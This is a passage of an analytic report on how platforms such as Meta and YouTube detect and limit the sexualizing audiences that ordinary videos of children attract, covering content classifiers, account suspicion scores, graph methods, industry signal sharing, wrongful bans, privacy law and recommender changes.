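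Meta's systems for ranking ads and ordinary posts have since become more closely linked. Meta (2025) describes a large ads model, launched that year, that learns from how people engage with ordinary posts as well as ads. The company says it aims to rank both with a single model. If a man has often watched videos of young girls, that history can now influence which ads he sees. This does not show that a photo posted without payment would reach an audience as male as that of the Times's ads, and nobody outside Meta can run the same comparison on ordinary posts.

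Other merchants' experiences suggest that the problem extends beyond one jeweller, though they may have spoken to the Times because they had noticed it. At Young Days, a children's clothing company in Utah, the share of men in its ads' audience more than doubled within months with no major change in targeting, and sales suffered. Lindsey Rowse, who owns a dancewear shop in Pennsylvania, said that men had made up as much as 75% of her audience when she did not exclude them, and that few of them bought anything. She now restricts her ads to women. She also limits how often she shares photos of child models in her ordinary posts, because those often attract men too, though she said she did not know how people found them.

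## Why tools that judge the video alone miss the harm

Meta's software checks every ad before it runs, and Meta says the check covers images, video and text. The New York Times's ads with the five-year-old correctly passed, because nothing in the photos broke Meta's rules. Former Meta employees who knew the ad and recommendation systems told Keller and Valentino-DeVries that safety teams tried to spot harmful ads, such as those for scams or illegal drugs, but found it harder to identify harmless ads that were reaching potentially harmful audiences. Most tools that platforms use to protect children have the same weakness, because they process videos, images or text without information about who will receive them.

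### What the tools take in and decide

Platforms find copies of known CSAM by reducing each upload to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looking for it in a database of hashes from confirmed abuse images. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that perceptual hashes work from a simplified version of the picture, so a copy with minor edits still produces the same hash. It also recommends that people review possible matches, because two different pictures can occasionally produce the same hash. Matching identifies known material at scale but cannot detect new material, as *CaseLinker* (2026) points out.

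For new material, platforms use classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and score each image or video for how likely it is to contain nudity or abuse. If the score passes a threshold, the platform removes the item or sends it to a reviewer. Of the 60 companies in the Tech Coalition, an industry group, 41 used image classifiers against child exploitation in 2025, up from 13 in 2022, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. The number using video classifiers rose from 4 to 32. Some of the increase probably reflects new members.

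Text filters do the same for captions, comments and messages. YouTube said in 2019 that a new classifier had helped it remove twice as many rule-breaking comments.

Human reviewers judge many of the uncertain cases by the platform's written rules, which can themselves let abuse through. The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges* says Meta reportedly told moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when judging pictures of young people. That instruction matters for sexual images of teenagers, but makes no difference to a video of a six-year-old's birthday party, where the child's age is obvious and nothing is sexual.

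The newest tools are multimodal models, which process pictures and language together. *KidsNanny* (2026) notes that older image classifiers cannot detect a threat in text inside a picture, or one that depends on how the parts of a post relate. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies text and images together against a standard list of hazards, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). *CompAgent* (2025) describes other models that compare an image with a written policy and give reasons for their verdict. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has begun testing moderation tools built on large language models. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits such models with cutting adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from about 0.10% of views to about 0.07% in half a year.

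These models can interpret a post far better than a nudity classifier can. But if their only input is the post, they will still classify the birthday party video the same way no matter who is watching it.

### Why no threshold works

The point can be put formally. Any tool of this kind computes a score f(item), and the platform acts when the score reaches some threshold t. The harm from a recommendation is

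h(item, audience, surrounding feed)

For CSAM, the last two inputs hardly matter. The image is illegal and violates the child no matter who has it, so a tool can judge it from the item alone in nearly every case. In a letter to the US Senate, Meta (2026) says it removes material that exploits children "regardless of the context or the person's motivation for sharing it." That rule is sensible for such material, but most of the harm from an ordinary video of a child comes from the context.

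Imagine that a family uploads the same clip twice. Thirty relatives watch the first copy. The recommender shows the second to thirty strangers who sexualize children, in between similar clips of other children. The two items are identical, so

f(first copy) = f(second copy)

and the platform will act on both copies or on neither, whatever value it chooses for t. A bigger model or more training data would not change this, because the information that distinguishes the copies is missing from the input.

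Real videos do differ, of course, and some probably attract a sexualizing audience more often than others. The most that a tool can do with the item alone is to estimate the average harm across the audiences that such a video tends to get:

f*(item) = E[ h(item, audience, surrounding feed) | item ]

This estimate could be useful, because a video's content carries some information about who will watch it. That is how the Google Research model, trained on co-viewing data, could place new uploads near videos with similar audiences. But the estimate is an average for a type of video, so every family that films the same sort of occasion gets the same one, including the many whose videos only relatives see.

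Judging a video soon after it is uploaded can also miss harm that comes from the audience it gains later. YouTube said that it removed more than 800,000 videos for child safety violations in the first three months of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. Videos that break the rules need to be removed that quickly. But the home video that Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found with more than 250,000 views presumably had the same content when it had ten. A tool that judges the video alone would have given it the same score both times, even though its audience had changed.

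### What happens when a platform lowers the threshold

A platform could respond by making its classifier stricter. Suppose the platform has 10 million videos of children. Of these, 10,000 break a rule, another 10,000 are ordinary but go mainly to a sexualizing audience, and the remaining 9.98 million are ordinary and go to relatives, friends and other children. The table shows how many of each the platform would remove at three thresholds, if the sexualizing audience's choices are unrelated to the classifier's score. All the numbers are invented.

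| Threshold | Rule-breaking videos removed | Ordinary videos removed, sexualizing audience | Ordinary videos removed, other audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 1 | 998 |
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 100 | 99,800 |
| 0.1 | 9,990 | 3,000 | 2,994,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the platform removes 990 more rule-breaking videos and almost 3 million more family videos. In the bottom row, it still leaves up 7,000 of the 10,000 ordinary videos with a sexualizing audience. In every row, it removes 998 harmlessly watched videos for each one with a sexualizing audience, which is the ratio in which the two kinds exist.

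The assumption behind the table may be too pessimistic. If the videos this audience prefers were ten times as likely to be flagged as other ordinary videos, the platform would lose about 100 harmlessly watched videos for each one it was trying to catch. To lose only one, the videos this audience prefers would have to be about a thousand times as likely to be flagged.

In the top row, 90% of removals hit a video that broke a rule. Meta calls this figure enforcement precision, and for all its removals it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. In the middle row it falls to 9%. Companies therefore have good reason to stay near the top of the table. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains that the company sets a high threshold for removing suspected hate speech automatically, because a lower one would hurt people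 who were describing or condemning it. (Precision also improves if a company just attempts less. Social Media Today remarks that a platform removing far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes.)

False accusations of child exploitation are particularly damaging. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people contacted the BBC after Meta banned their accounts, and many said the company had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse. A parent whose holiday video triggered such an accusation would have to worry about the accusation as well as the lost video. Flagging more content also takes up investigators' time. When Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the police received many duplicate reports, a problem Meta says it has since fixed.

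### Clothed pictures of known victims

In its Instagram tests, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recognised clothed children who also appear in a database of confirmed abuse material. According to Fox Business, the Centre said abusers often use images of these girls to advertise illegal content.

A hash identifies a picture, not a person, so other pictures of an abused child won't match the abuse images in the database. A nudity classifier won't flag them either, because they contain no nudity. The Centre could recognize the children because it knew them from the abuse material, and so could some of the intended viewers. To anyone else, the pictures might look like any other pictures of a child. The harm again depends on the audience, in this case on what they already know.

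Companies could close part of this gap without looking at the audience. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants them to remove every image associated with an abusive incident, including the many that do not meet the definitions in criminal law. If specialists added those images to the databases, ordinary matching would find the copies. This would help children whose abuse investigators already know about, but only with pictures that someone had catalogued. It would not help a child in a family video with no abuse behind it, because no one would have a reason to add that video to a database.

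The Centre's finding, as reported, includes no count, so it does not show how common such pictures are on Instagram or what proportion broke its rules.

### What the enforcement statistics leave out

Meta says it removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content from Facebook and Instagram between October and December 2025, and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the formula behind the percentage:

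proactive rate = items Meta found and acted on before a user report / all items Meta acted on

According to the same page, the rate does not reflect violations the company never detected, or how often people viewed an item before its removal. Suppose a platform has 1,000 items that break the rules, finds 480 itself, learns of 20 from users and misses the other 500. Its proactive rate is 480 / 500, or 96%, even though half the material is still up.

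User reports also depend on who sees the videos. The more accurately a recommender sends rule-breaking videos only to viewers who want them, the fewer reports come in. The proactive rate leaves out videos that nobody reports and the software misses, so accurate targeting could even raise it.

Ordinary videos served to viewers who sexualize the children in them appear in neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction. They are also missing from the counts of items removed, items users appeal, and items Meta restores, because all these measures include a video only if it has been suspected of breaking a rule.

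Prevalence comes closer to capturing the harm, since it measures what people see. Meta defines it as the estimated percentage of all views that were of violating content. But a view of an ordinary video of a child counts as non-violating, whoever is watching. If a recommender delivered a million more of these views to people with a sexual interest in children, total views would rise but violating views would not, so prevalence would fall very slightly.

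A more informative statistic would be the share of views on an ordinary video of a child that come from accounts the platform considers a risk to children. Meta already estimates which accounts those are, but none of the five metrics in its enforcement report combines that estimate with what those accounts are shown.

### Where item-level tools do help

The existing tools are still useful. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that its apps sent 2.6 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025, over 2 million of them for photos and videos containing CSAM. Matching is also improving. Companies use different kinds of video hash, which made it hard to check uploads against a common database, but a joint project has now produced compatible hashes for more than 784,000 videos, according to the Tech Coalition.

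Better detection would also catch some of what outside tests found, because the feeds that The Wall Street Journal and Maldita.es recorded contained material that broke the platforms' rules. One reason such material gets missed is that automated systems have more trouble with video than with text or still images, as Fox Business reported in 2023, though multimodal models may well have narrowed that gap since. How far these models can solve the wider problem depends on what share of the material shown to viewers who sexualize children breaks a rule, and no platform has published that figure.

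Captions and comments can contain signs of harm that the video does not. In 2021 Meta extended its rules to cover accounts, pages and groups devoted to sharing innocent images of children with inappropriate captions or comments. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, said that "the accompanying text can help us better determine" whether the content sexualizes children (Malay Mail, 2021). In early 2025 the company removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualized comments or asking for sexual images, and another 500,000 accounts linked to them.

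Viewers write the comments, so a tool that analyzes comments along with the video gets a little information about who is watching, though only about those who comment. YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors, which protects children from the comments but also removes this evidence.

Another sign is a stranger reposting videos from a dozen different families, which a platform could detect by hashing, since hashing works on any picture. That would expose the collector, but would not show whether the recommender was assembling a similar collection from the families' own uploads.

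### Whether more context would close the gap

Meta's recommendation technology already combines information about content and viewers, which its item-level tools do not. In July 2026, the company described a new ad system that uses large language models to reason about "ad content and user preferences together", according to PPC Land. In principle, a safety model could also use both kinds of information.

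Meta (2026) describes an AI system of this kind that detected an attempt to take over an account from the combination of a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. Each would have looked harmless to a reviewer in isolation. Similarly, every video in a feed full of other people's children may be fine on its own.

How much of the gap a model could close depends on what it receives:

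- With the uploader's other videos, it could often tell a family's channel from a stranger's collection.
- With the rest of the viewer's feed, it could pick out a stream that alternates between children and adult sexual content, as the Journal's did. A feed of nothing but ordinary child videos would remain ambiguous, because a grandmother might have one too.
- With the viewing histories of the people who receive a video, it could begin to distinguish the two identical copies of the family's clip.

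At that last stage, the model estimates h instead of computing f(item). It assesses viewers as well as videos, so its mistakes will affect innocent viewers as well as innocent uploaders.

A tool that took the viewer into account would also have to check every showing of a video, instead of checking each video once. *KidsNanny* reports that LlavaGuard, a multimodal safety model, takes more than four seconds to check a single image. At that speed, checking one image from each of a billion daily showings would require about 46,000 copies of the model running around the clock. A platform could greatly reduce this by screening with a smaller model first, or by checking only a sample of feeds that contain many videos of children.

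Training data may be harder to get than computing power. A reviewer can label an image as nudity by looking at it, but cannot tell from a video of a birthday party whether its delivery was harmful. The reviewer would need to know who received the video and what else those people watch, and even then might be unable to tell a doting relative from someone with a sexual interest in the child. Meta's published successes with its newer systems involve scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and adult solicitation, where a human investigator can usually establish afterwards what happened.

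## Detecting the problem from who is watching

To tell apart two identical copies of a family's clip, a platform needs some estimate of who is watching each one. It can use a suspicion score, meaning an estimate from an account's behaviour of how likely it is to pose a risk to children. Meta already makes such estimates for adult accounts, mainly to keep dangerous adults away from teenagers. A score will often be wrong about an individual, but a platform can learn a lot about a video's audience by adding up its viewers' scores.

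### How an account gets a score

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes profiling in *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* A company collects data about an account, software analyses the data and produces an assessment such as a risk score, and the company applies that assessment to the account. The ICO says companies might consider these tools where content alone is not enough to detect a harm, as with ordinary videos of children.

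The inputs include what an account does and how other people respond to it. Hardly any of this means much in isolation, so the software combines many signals. A standard way to do so is a weighted sum, like the ones that rank videos:

log-odds of risk = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x records whether a signal is present, and b is a starting value that reflects how rare risky accounts are. Engineers can fit the weights to accounts that investigators have already reviewed. A simpler system just counts signals.

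Meta's *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (2023) describes something like the simpler system. Meta monitors more than 60 signals, limits what potentially suspicious adults can do, and automatically disables an account that shows enough of the signals. It does not publish the thresholds, and people who knew them could stay just below them.

According to Meta's *Online child protection*, the company does not recommend young people's accounts to these adults or let them comment on young people's posts. It also avoids recommending suspicious adults to one another, and in July 2025 it extended its recommendation limits to accounts that mainly feature children. Meta uses a tool called Macsa ("Malicious Child Safety Actor") to screen accounts that sell subscriptions for signs of suspicious activity involving children, according to IAPP's *Social media subscription tool allegedly enabled child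 exploitation* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. It is unclear how Macsa relates to the 60 signals.

Meta's automatic removals have increased since 2023. It removed more than 90,000 accounts this way in the last five months of that year, or about 18,000 a month, and over 4 million suspicious accounts from Facebook and Instagram in 2025, or more than 330,000 a month. Meta credits better technology, but a lower threshold for removal would also have raised the number, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same systems.

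A score based on how users behave towards young people may miss many of the viewers who sexualize them. Someone who watches strangers' home videos but never contacts anybody gives other users nothing to react to, and may not have broken any rules.

### Rare offenders and frequent mistakes

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 pose a risk to children. Its detector flags 80% of the risky accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 800 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 7% of the flags are right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

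A risky account is 80 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged, so a flag raises the chance that an account is risky from 0.1% to 7%. But a flagged account is still more than twelve times as likely to be harmless as risky, because harmless accounts outnumber risky ones by 999 to 1.

A platform can ask for more evidence before it takes harsher action:

| Threshold | Risky accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
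|---|---|---|---|
| Low, for limiting recommendations | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| High, for disabling an account | 300 | 100 | 75% |

At the high threshold, the platform leaves 700 of the 1,000 risky accounts in place and still disables 100 harmless ones. Meta has not said how many of its 4 million removals in 2025 were mistakes, but even a 1% error rate would mean 40,000. If the removals were only as precise as Instagram's enforcement overall, about 92%, there would be 320,000 mistakes.

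### Counting flags by video

The same detector is much more useful when a platform looks at all the viewers of a video together. If p is the share of viewers who are risky, the share with a flag should be about

flagged share = 0.8 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

For three videos with 500 viewers each, this gives:

| Risky viewers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of viewers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
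| 40% | 160 | 3 | 33% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 0.1%, as on the whole platform | 0.4 | 5 | 1% |

Most of the 163 flagged viewers of the first video are risky, though nobody could say with confidence which ones. The difference between 163 flags and five is far too large to be due to chance. Suppose the platform sends a video to a reviewer when at least 20 of its 500 viewers are flagged. If the detector's mistakes are independent of one another, an ordinary video would reach that threshold by chance about once in a million times. A platform with 10 million ordinary videos of children would send about ten to reviewers by mistake, even if each had 500 viewers. A video whose audience was 10% risky would almost always reach the threshold.

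This works even with a much worse detector. If it caught only 10% of risky accounts, perhaps because most of them only watch videos, the first video would still have about 23 flagged viewers, compared with about five for the ordinary one.

The problem is harder to detect when a video has few viewers. Among ten viewers, two or more would be flagged by chance on about one ordinary video in 200, or 50,000 videos on the same platform. The platform could wait for more views, but by then more strangers would have watched the child. Pooling the viewers of all of a family's videos would give an earlier answer.

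Meta already uses a rule of this kind for Facebook groups: it stops suggesting a group to new people when more than a certain percentage of its members show potentially suspicious behaviour. Meta describes the rule only for groups, but the calculation would be the same for a video's viewers.

Judging a post by its audience has worked well in at least one other field. *Some Like it Hoax* (Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues, 2017) classified 15,500 Facebook posts as hoaxes or genuine using only the list of people who liked each one. Its best method, trained on about 80 labelled posts, classified more than 99% of the rest correctly. The test was easier than it sounds, because the study counted every post from a conspiracy page as a hoax and every post from a science page as genuine. The method may largely have recognised the regular followers of certain pages.

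A harder test at Facebook gave a more modest result. In *TIES*, Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) trained a model on the sequence of reactions, comments and shares that each post received, together with an embedding of the person behind each one. They tested it on about 130,000 posts, roughly a tenth of them labelled as misinformation. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower than one that used only text and images. A model that used both kinds of data scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than the one that used only text and images. The content of an ordinary video of a child offers little evidence, so a detector would have to rely almost entirely on data about the audience.

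### What flagged accounts receive

A platform can also start from the flagged accounts and check what its recommender shows them. Meta did this in 2019, according to an internal document that the US Federal Trade Commission presented in court. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) reports that minors' accounts made up 27% of Instagram's follow suggestions to people it had labelled as "groomers", compared with 7% for adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended 2 million minors' accounts to the labelled adults. According to a court filing quoted in After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, 22% of these recommendations led to a follow request.

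The odds of Instagram suggesting a minor were about five times as high for a labelled adult as for an average one. Wrong labels may hide part of the difference. If half the labelled adults were harmless and Instagram suggested minors to them at the average rate of 7%, the rate for the other half must have been 47%. But some harmless adults, such as youth coaches, may have been labelled because they had many young contacts, which would also have led Instagram to suggest more minors to them.

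The figures cover recommended accounts, many presumably belonging to teenagers, rather than videos of younger children that parents post. They are still among the few published internal measurements of what a platform recommended to people it considered a risk to children. They also show that Meta could compare the recommendations that flagged and unflagged adults received seven years ago. According to After Babel's account of the same filing, an internal audit three years later found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially dangerous adults to teenagers in a single day.

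### When the same mistake repeats

The calculation for 500 viewers assumes that the detector wrongly flags harmless viewers at the same rate for every video. That is probably false for videos of children. A detector that treats frequently watching such videos as suspicious will wrongly flag many teachers, coaches and grandparents, and these people watch the same videos.

Suppose a dance school posts a clip that 500 parents, teachers and former pupils watch. None of them is a risk, but the detector wrongly flags 20% of people with this kind of viewing history, instead of the usual 1%. The video then has 100 flagged viewers. Putting 20% into the formula gives

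p = (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.24

and the platform would conclude that about a quarter of the audience is dangerous. A larger audience would not correct the mistake. Independent errors average out as the number of viewers grows, but shared ones remain at 20% however many people watch.

The platform can reduce the problem in several ways. When it uses the score to assess ordinary videos of children, it can leave viewing of such videos out of the score so that it doesn't partly count the same evidence twice. It can compare a dance school's video with videos from other dance schools instead of with the site average. It can also have investigators review a random sample of flagged viewers from different kinds of audience, to find out whether the rate of wrong flags in each is 1% or 20%. This review matters most, because the whole calculation depends on that rate and the platform would otherwise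 have to guess it.

### Following links between accounts

Graph methods also use an account's connections. They link accounts and posts through friendships or likes, and treat unknown cases as more suspicious when they are linked to known ones.

Tacchini and colleagues used one such method. A known hoax starts with a score of −1 and a known genuine post with 1. For each user, the method adds up the positive scores of the posts they liked (g) and the size of the negative ones (h). It then computes approximately

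user score = (g − h) / (g + h + 10)

The 10 prevents a few likes from determining a score. The method then scores the unlabelled posts from their users in the same way, rescores the users from the posts, and repeats this five times.

The same calculation can be applied to videos that break child safety rules instead of hoaxes. An account that liked five of them scores −5/15, or −0.33. An ordinary video liked by ten such accounts and nobody else scores −3.3/13.3, or −0.25. A grandmother who likes only that video scores −0.25/10.25, or −0.02. But if she likes 20 videos with the same score, hers falls to −5/15, the same as the accounts that liked the rule-breaking videos. Liking videos with positive scores would raise her score again, provided the platform had labelled enough harmless family videos.

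Flags can spread many steps through such links. *Detecting Pathogenic Social Media Accounts without Content or Network Structure* (2019) describes an algorithm that first selects accounts with a high score. It then applies a slightly lower threshold to accounts that shared the same items as a selected account, and repeats this with each newly selected group. If the first threshold is 0.9 and each step lowers it by 0.1, an account five steps away needs a score of only 0.4 to be selected. Lowering the threshold helps find less obvious members of a network, but it also means that one wrong flag makes wrong flags more likely for people with similar habits. These shared mistakes can distort a count of flagged viewers.

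Much of Meta's enforcement already relies on links between accounts. Between late August and the end of December 2023, the company took action against 2.2 million Facebook accounts and 1.4 million Instagram accounts because of their links to accounts that had broken its child safety rules. That is about 40 times as many as it removed automatically over roughly the same period for showing too many of the 60 signals. Meta also hides a group from Facebook's search if its membership overlaps with that of groups it has removed.

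Much of the research on these methods concerns fake accounts, which tend to have few connections to real people. *Trollslayer* (2018) points out that the methods fail when enough real users befriend a fake account. Most viewers with a sexual interest in children presumably have genuine accounts connected to relatives and colleagues, so a method that looks for isolated accounts would not find them. Looking for accounts that watch the same videos is more promising, but also more likely to flag other people who watch a lot of videos of children.

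New accounts have no links or history, so standard graph methods typically do not work on them, as *Friend or Faux* (2020) explains. Using Facebook data, it found that new fake accounts could be detected from how they approached people and how those people reacted. This would help against someone who starts contacting children, but hardly against someone who only watches. If most of a video's viewers have new accounts, few will be flagged, whatever the audience is like. The platform can at least treat a low count in such cases as missing evidence rather than a sign of safety.

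### Lantern

Someone banned from one company's app can continue on another's. Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies warn one another. The coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 participating companies, three of them financial institutions. The companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, bringing the total since launch to 2,047,982.

| Type of signal shared in 2025 | Number |
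|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes of images and videos | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI image tools | 32,729 |
| Information about accounts | 6,941 |

Fewer than 1% of the signals concerned accounts, but these can matter a great deal. In one case, signals from the streaming site Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys and to be head coach at a children's football academy in the UK. Police later arrested him.

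The companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 as a result of Lantern, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The drop may be real, but reporting is voluntary and companies have changed how they track results. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges that companies are sharing less account information, and it wants to reverse that decline.

Lantern can do little about ordinary videos of children, because companies may share only signals that relate to violations of their rules on child sexual exploitation. A company should therefore have nothing to share about someone who watches hundreds of strangers' family videos without breaking a rule. That restriction seems right, because a suspicion that is 7% likely to be correct would do far more damage if it were shared with 30 other companies.

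BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that signals lose context when they pass between companies, and that one mistake could shut a person out of several platforms. To address this, Lantern's rules require a manual review before a company uploads a signal and another before a recipient acts on it, so no account loses access automatically because of a signal. Participants also agree not to accept direct government contributions to the database.

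### False accusations and appeals

Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old sports photographer with nearly 20,000 Instagram followers, lost his account in July 2026. Meta told him he had broken its rules on the sexualization of children and rejected his appeal, but restored the account after a television station intervened, according to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026). After journalists asked about another case, Meta told the family of a Maryland girl who posted about her dogs that "we got this wrong", according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. A Chicago teacher told CBS News that Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes.

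None of these reports establishes whether a behavioural score, an image classifier or something else caused the ban, but they do show how a wrong flag can harm a user if the platform acts on it automatically. In WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation*, Meta responded that "people can appeal if they think we've made a mistake", but an appeal does little good if a similar automated system repeats the first decision.

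The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on a case about threats to a journalist. Many came from people who said Meta had wrongly disabled their accounts for child exploitation. People who feel wronged are more likely to comment, and some may not have told the truth, so the comments cannot be used to estimate how often Meta makes this mistake. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board called for detailed reasons, appeals in which users can explain themselves, human review of difficult cases and disclosure of automation's role.

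Platforms can avoid most of this harm if they stop recommending videos of children to flagged accounts instead of banning them. A harmless adult who no longer receives videos of strangers' children loses almost nothing, so a platform can reasonably accept 9,990 such mistakes to reach 800 risky accounts. The same error rate could not be justified for bans. When the evidence comes from an audience count, the platform can limit how it recommends the video without accusing any viewer.

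Quiet limits also prevent people from contesting decisions, because they don't know about them. The ICO says in *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?* that companies have to balance openness against the risk of helping malicious users avoid detection. A company could explain that it scores accounts for child safety and what the consequences can be, without saying how to lower a score.

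### Privacy law

To find a few risky accounts, a company has to analyse the behaviour of all its users. Under the ICO's guidance, a platform would be profiling its users even if it stored only a total for each video and deleted the individual scores immediately. The analysis can also use data about an account's friends.

UK law gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life and about suspected crimes. A score designed to identify a sexual interest in children would probably count as information about sex life, and one that estimates whether someone has committed an offence could count as information about a suspected crime. The ICO says that an intended inference about someone's sex life is protected even if it is wrong. These rules do not forbid child safety scores, but the company has to show a legal basis and explain why the analysis is necessary and proportionate.

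Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with serious effects. In *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, the ICO considers a system that disables any account above a certain score to be fully automated. A ban may count as serious if someone loses income, as a photographer who finds clients on Instagram would. Under the guidance, the platform then needs a legal exception and safeguards, which can include human review. Changes to UK data protection law under a 2025 act are now in force, so the details may differ.

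### Checking the accuracy

Meta publishes how many accounts it removes, but not how many removals were wrong or how many dangerous accounts it missed. Most of what outsiders know about its internal labels comes from lawsuits.

An independent auditor could fairly easily estimate the share of wrong removals by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 removed accounts and the evidence against each. If the reviewers judged every case correctly, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The auditor could measure the rate of wrong flags in the same way for the audiences of dance schools, family channels and other accounts that post videos of children.

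Estimating how many risky accounts the detector misses is much harder. In the example with a million accounts, the 200 it misses are scattered among 989,210 unflagged accounts. A reviewer picking at random would have to examine about 5,000 of these to find one risky account, and might not recognise it.

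## Changing what the recommender may serve, and to whom

When a platform has good reason to think that a home video is going mainly to people with a sexual interest in children, it can stop recommending the video, either to everyone or only to accounts it considers a risk. It can also keep the recommender from learning from those accounts, limit how far the video spreads beyond its first viewers, or let the uploader decide whether it is recommended. Companies have tried some of these changes, usually in a limited form, and the rest are proposals.

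| Change | Where it acts | Who bears most of the cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending videos of children | Before candidate generation | Creators who want strangers to watch | YouTube limits some videos but declined to include all |
| Withhold them from accounts with high suspicion scores | Filter on the candidates | Harmless adults with high scores | Meta announced it in 2025 for accounts that mainly feature children |
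| Leave those accounts' behaviour out of the training data | Training | Users whose recommendations become less accurate | Proposal |
| Limit how far a video's audience may drift | Ranking and wider release | Creators whose videos would have found a new audience | Proposal |
| Let uploaders switch recommendation off | Before candidate generation | Parents, who have to know about the setting | Partly in use, through private accounts |

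### Not recommending videos of children

A platform could identify every video that shows a child and keep it out of candidate generation. Followers would still see the video and anyone with a link could open it, but the recommender would not offer it to strangers. The platform would need a classifier that recognises children, which is much easier than recognising harm because the video alone shows whether a child is in it.

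In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would start reducing recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules. In June, it extended the policy to videos of "minors in risky situations" and said it had already applied the change to tens of millions of videos. But it refused to exclude all videos of children from its recommendations. According to MIT Technology Review, the company was worried about the effect on family vloggers, some of whom have many millions of followers.

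Tens of millions of videos is a lot, even for a site that was recommending more than 200 million different videos a day on its home page. The weakness is in how YouTube chooses them. If a classifier judges risk from the video alone, the limit might apply to children in a swimming pool but not to a school concert, whoever is watching. YouTube's announcement included no figures for how much the limit reduced views by strangers.

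Outsiders cannot easily work out the effect either. After The New York Times told YouTube about the Brazilian pool video, the site's suggestions changed. Android Authority reports that YouTube denied changing them on purpose and said the algorithm was continuing to learn. If recommendations can shift that much without anyone deciding to change them, a reporter who sees an improvement cannot tell whether a new policy caused it.

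YouTube's concern about vloggers is reasonable, but it applies to a small share of the people who post videos of children. A family that posts for its relatives loses nothing if the platform stops recommending the video to strangers. A platform could therefore exempt channels with, say, more than 10,000 subscribers and still protect home videos with few views. The exemption would leave out children on large channels, who may well have the most viewers with a sexual interest in them.

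Classifier mistakes would also keep some videos without children from being recommended. In a hypothetical case, if a platform had a billion such videos and its classifier wrongly found a child in 0.1% of them, a million would lose their recommendations. The platform would also have to decide whether to restrict videos in which a child appears only briefly, such as walking through the kitchen while a parent is cooking. The subscription site OnlyFans avoids such questions by barring children from its content, so a cooking influencer there could not show her own children. Few general video platforms would accept a rule that strict.

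Meta had to make a similar choice before it launched Reels in 2020. Reels mostly shows videos from accounts the user does not follow, and two former employees told The Wall Street Journal that safety staff had warned that Reels would show videos of children and inappropriate content one after another. In the Journal's report, as carried by Fox Business, Meta's former head of youth policy, Vaishnavi J, says the safety review recommended that Meta either improve its detection of harmful content or not "recommend any minor content", meaning any videos of children. According to J, Meta did neither at the time. TikTok was then growing rapidly and attracting Instagram's young users and advertisers.

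Samantha Stetson, a Meta vice president, disputed that the company had neglected child safety. She said Meta had tested Reels for nearly a year before its wide release, with "a robust set of safety controls and measures". This doesn't contradict J's account, because Meta could have had many safety controls without adopting either recommendation.

Of the two options in the review, better detection might have removed the sexual videos from the chain, but only the second option would have stopped the ordinary videos of children from going to the same viewers. It would also have been least disruptive before the launch, when no family vlogger yet depended on recommendations from Reels.

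In late 2023, a Meta spokesman told the Journal that it was not reasonable to prevent inappropriate recommendations by bluntly restricting features that also connect people with acceptable content, To Vima reported. He cited cancer support groups and job listings as examples of what the recommender does well. A rule limited to videos of children would not affect either of these.

### Withholding them from suspicious accounts

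A narrower rule leaves the videos in circulation but stops recommending them to accounts with high suspicion scores. Meta announced such a rule for adult-run accounts that mainly feature children in *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025). It said it would avoid recommending these accounts to potentially suspicious adults, such as those teenagers have blocked, and avoid recommending those adults to the accounts. It also said it would make it harder for them to find each other through search and would hide the adults' comments.

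The rule covers a mother who runs an account about her daughter's gymnastics, but probably not one who posts a video of her daughter among pictures of food and holidays. Meta also described the rule as applying to account recommendations and did not say whether it applies to each reel in a feed, which is the more important question for ordinary videos of children.

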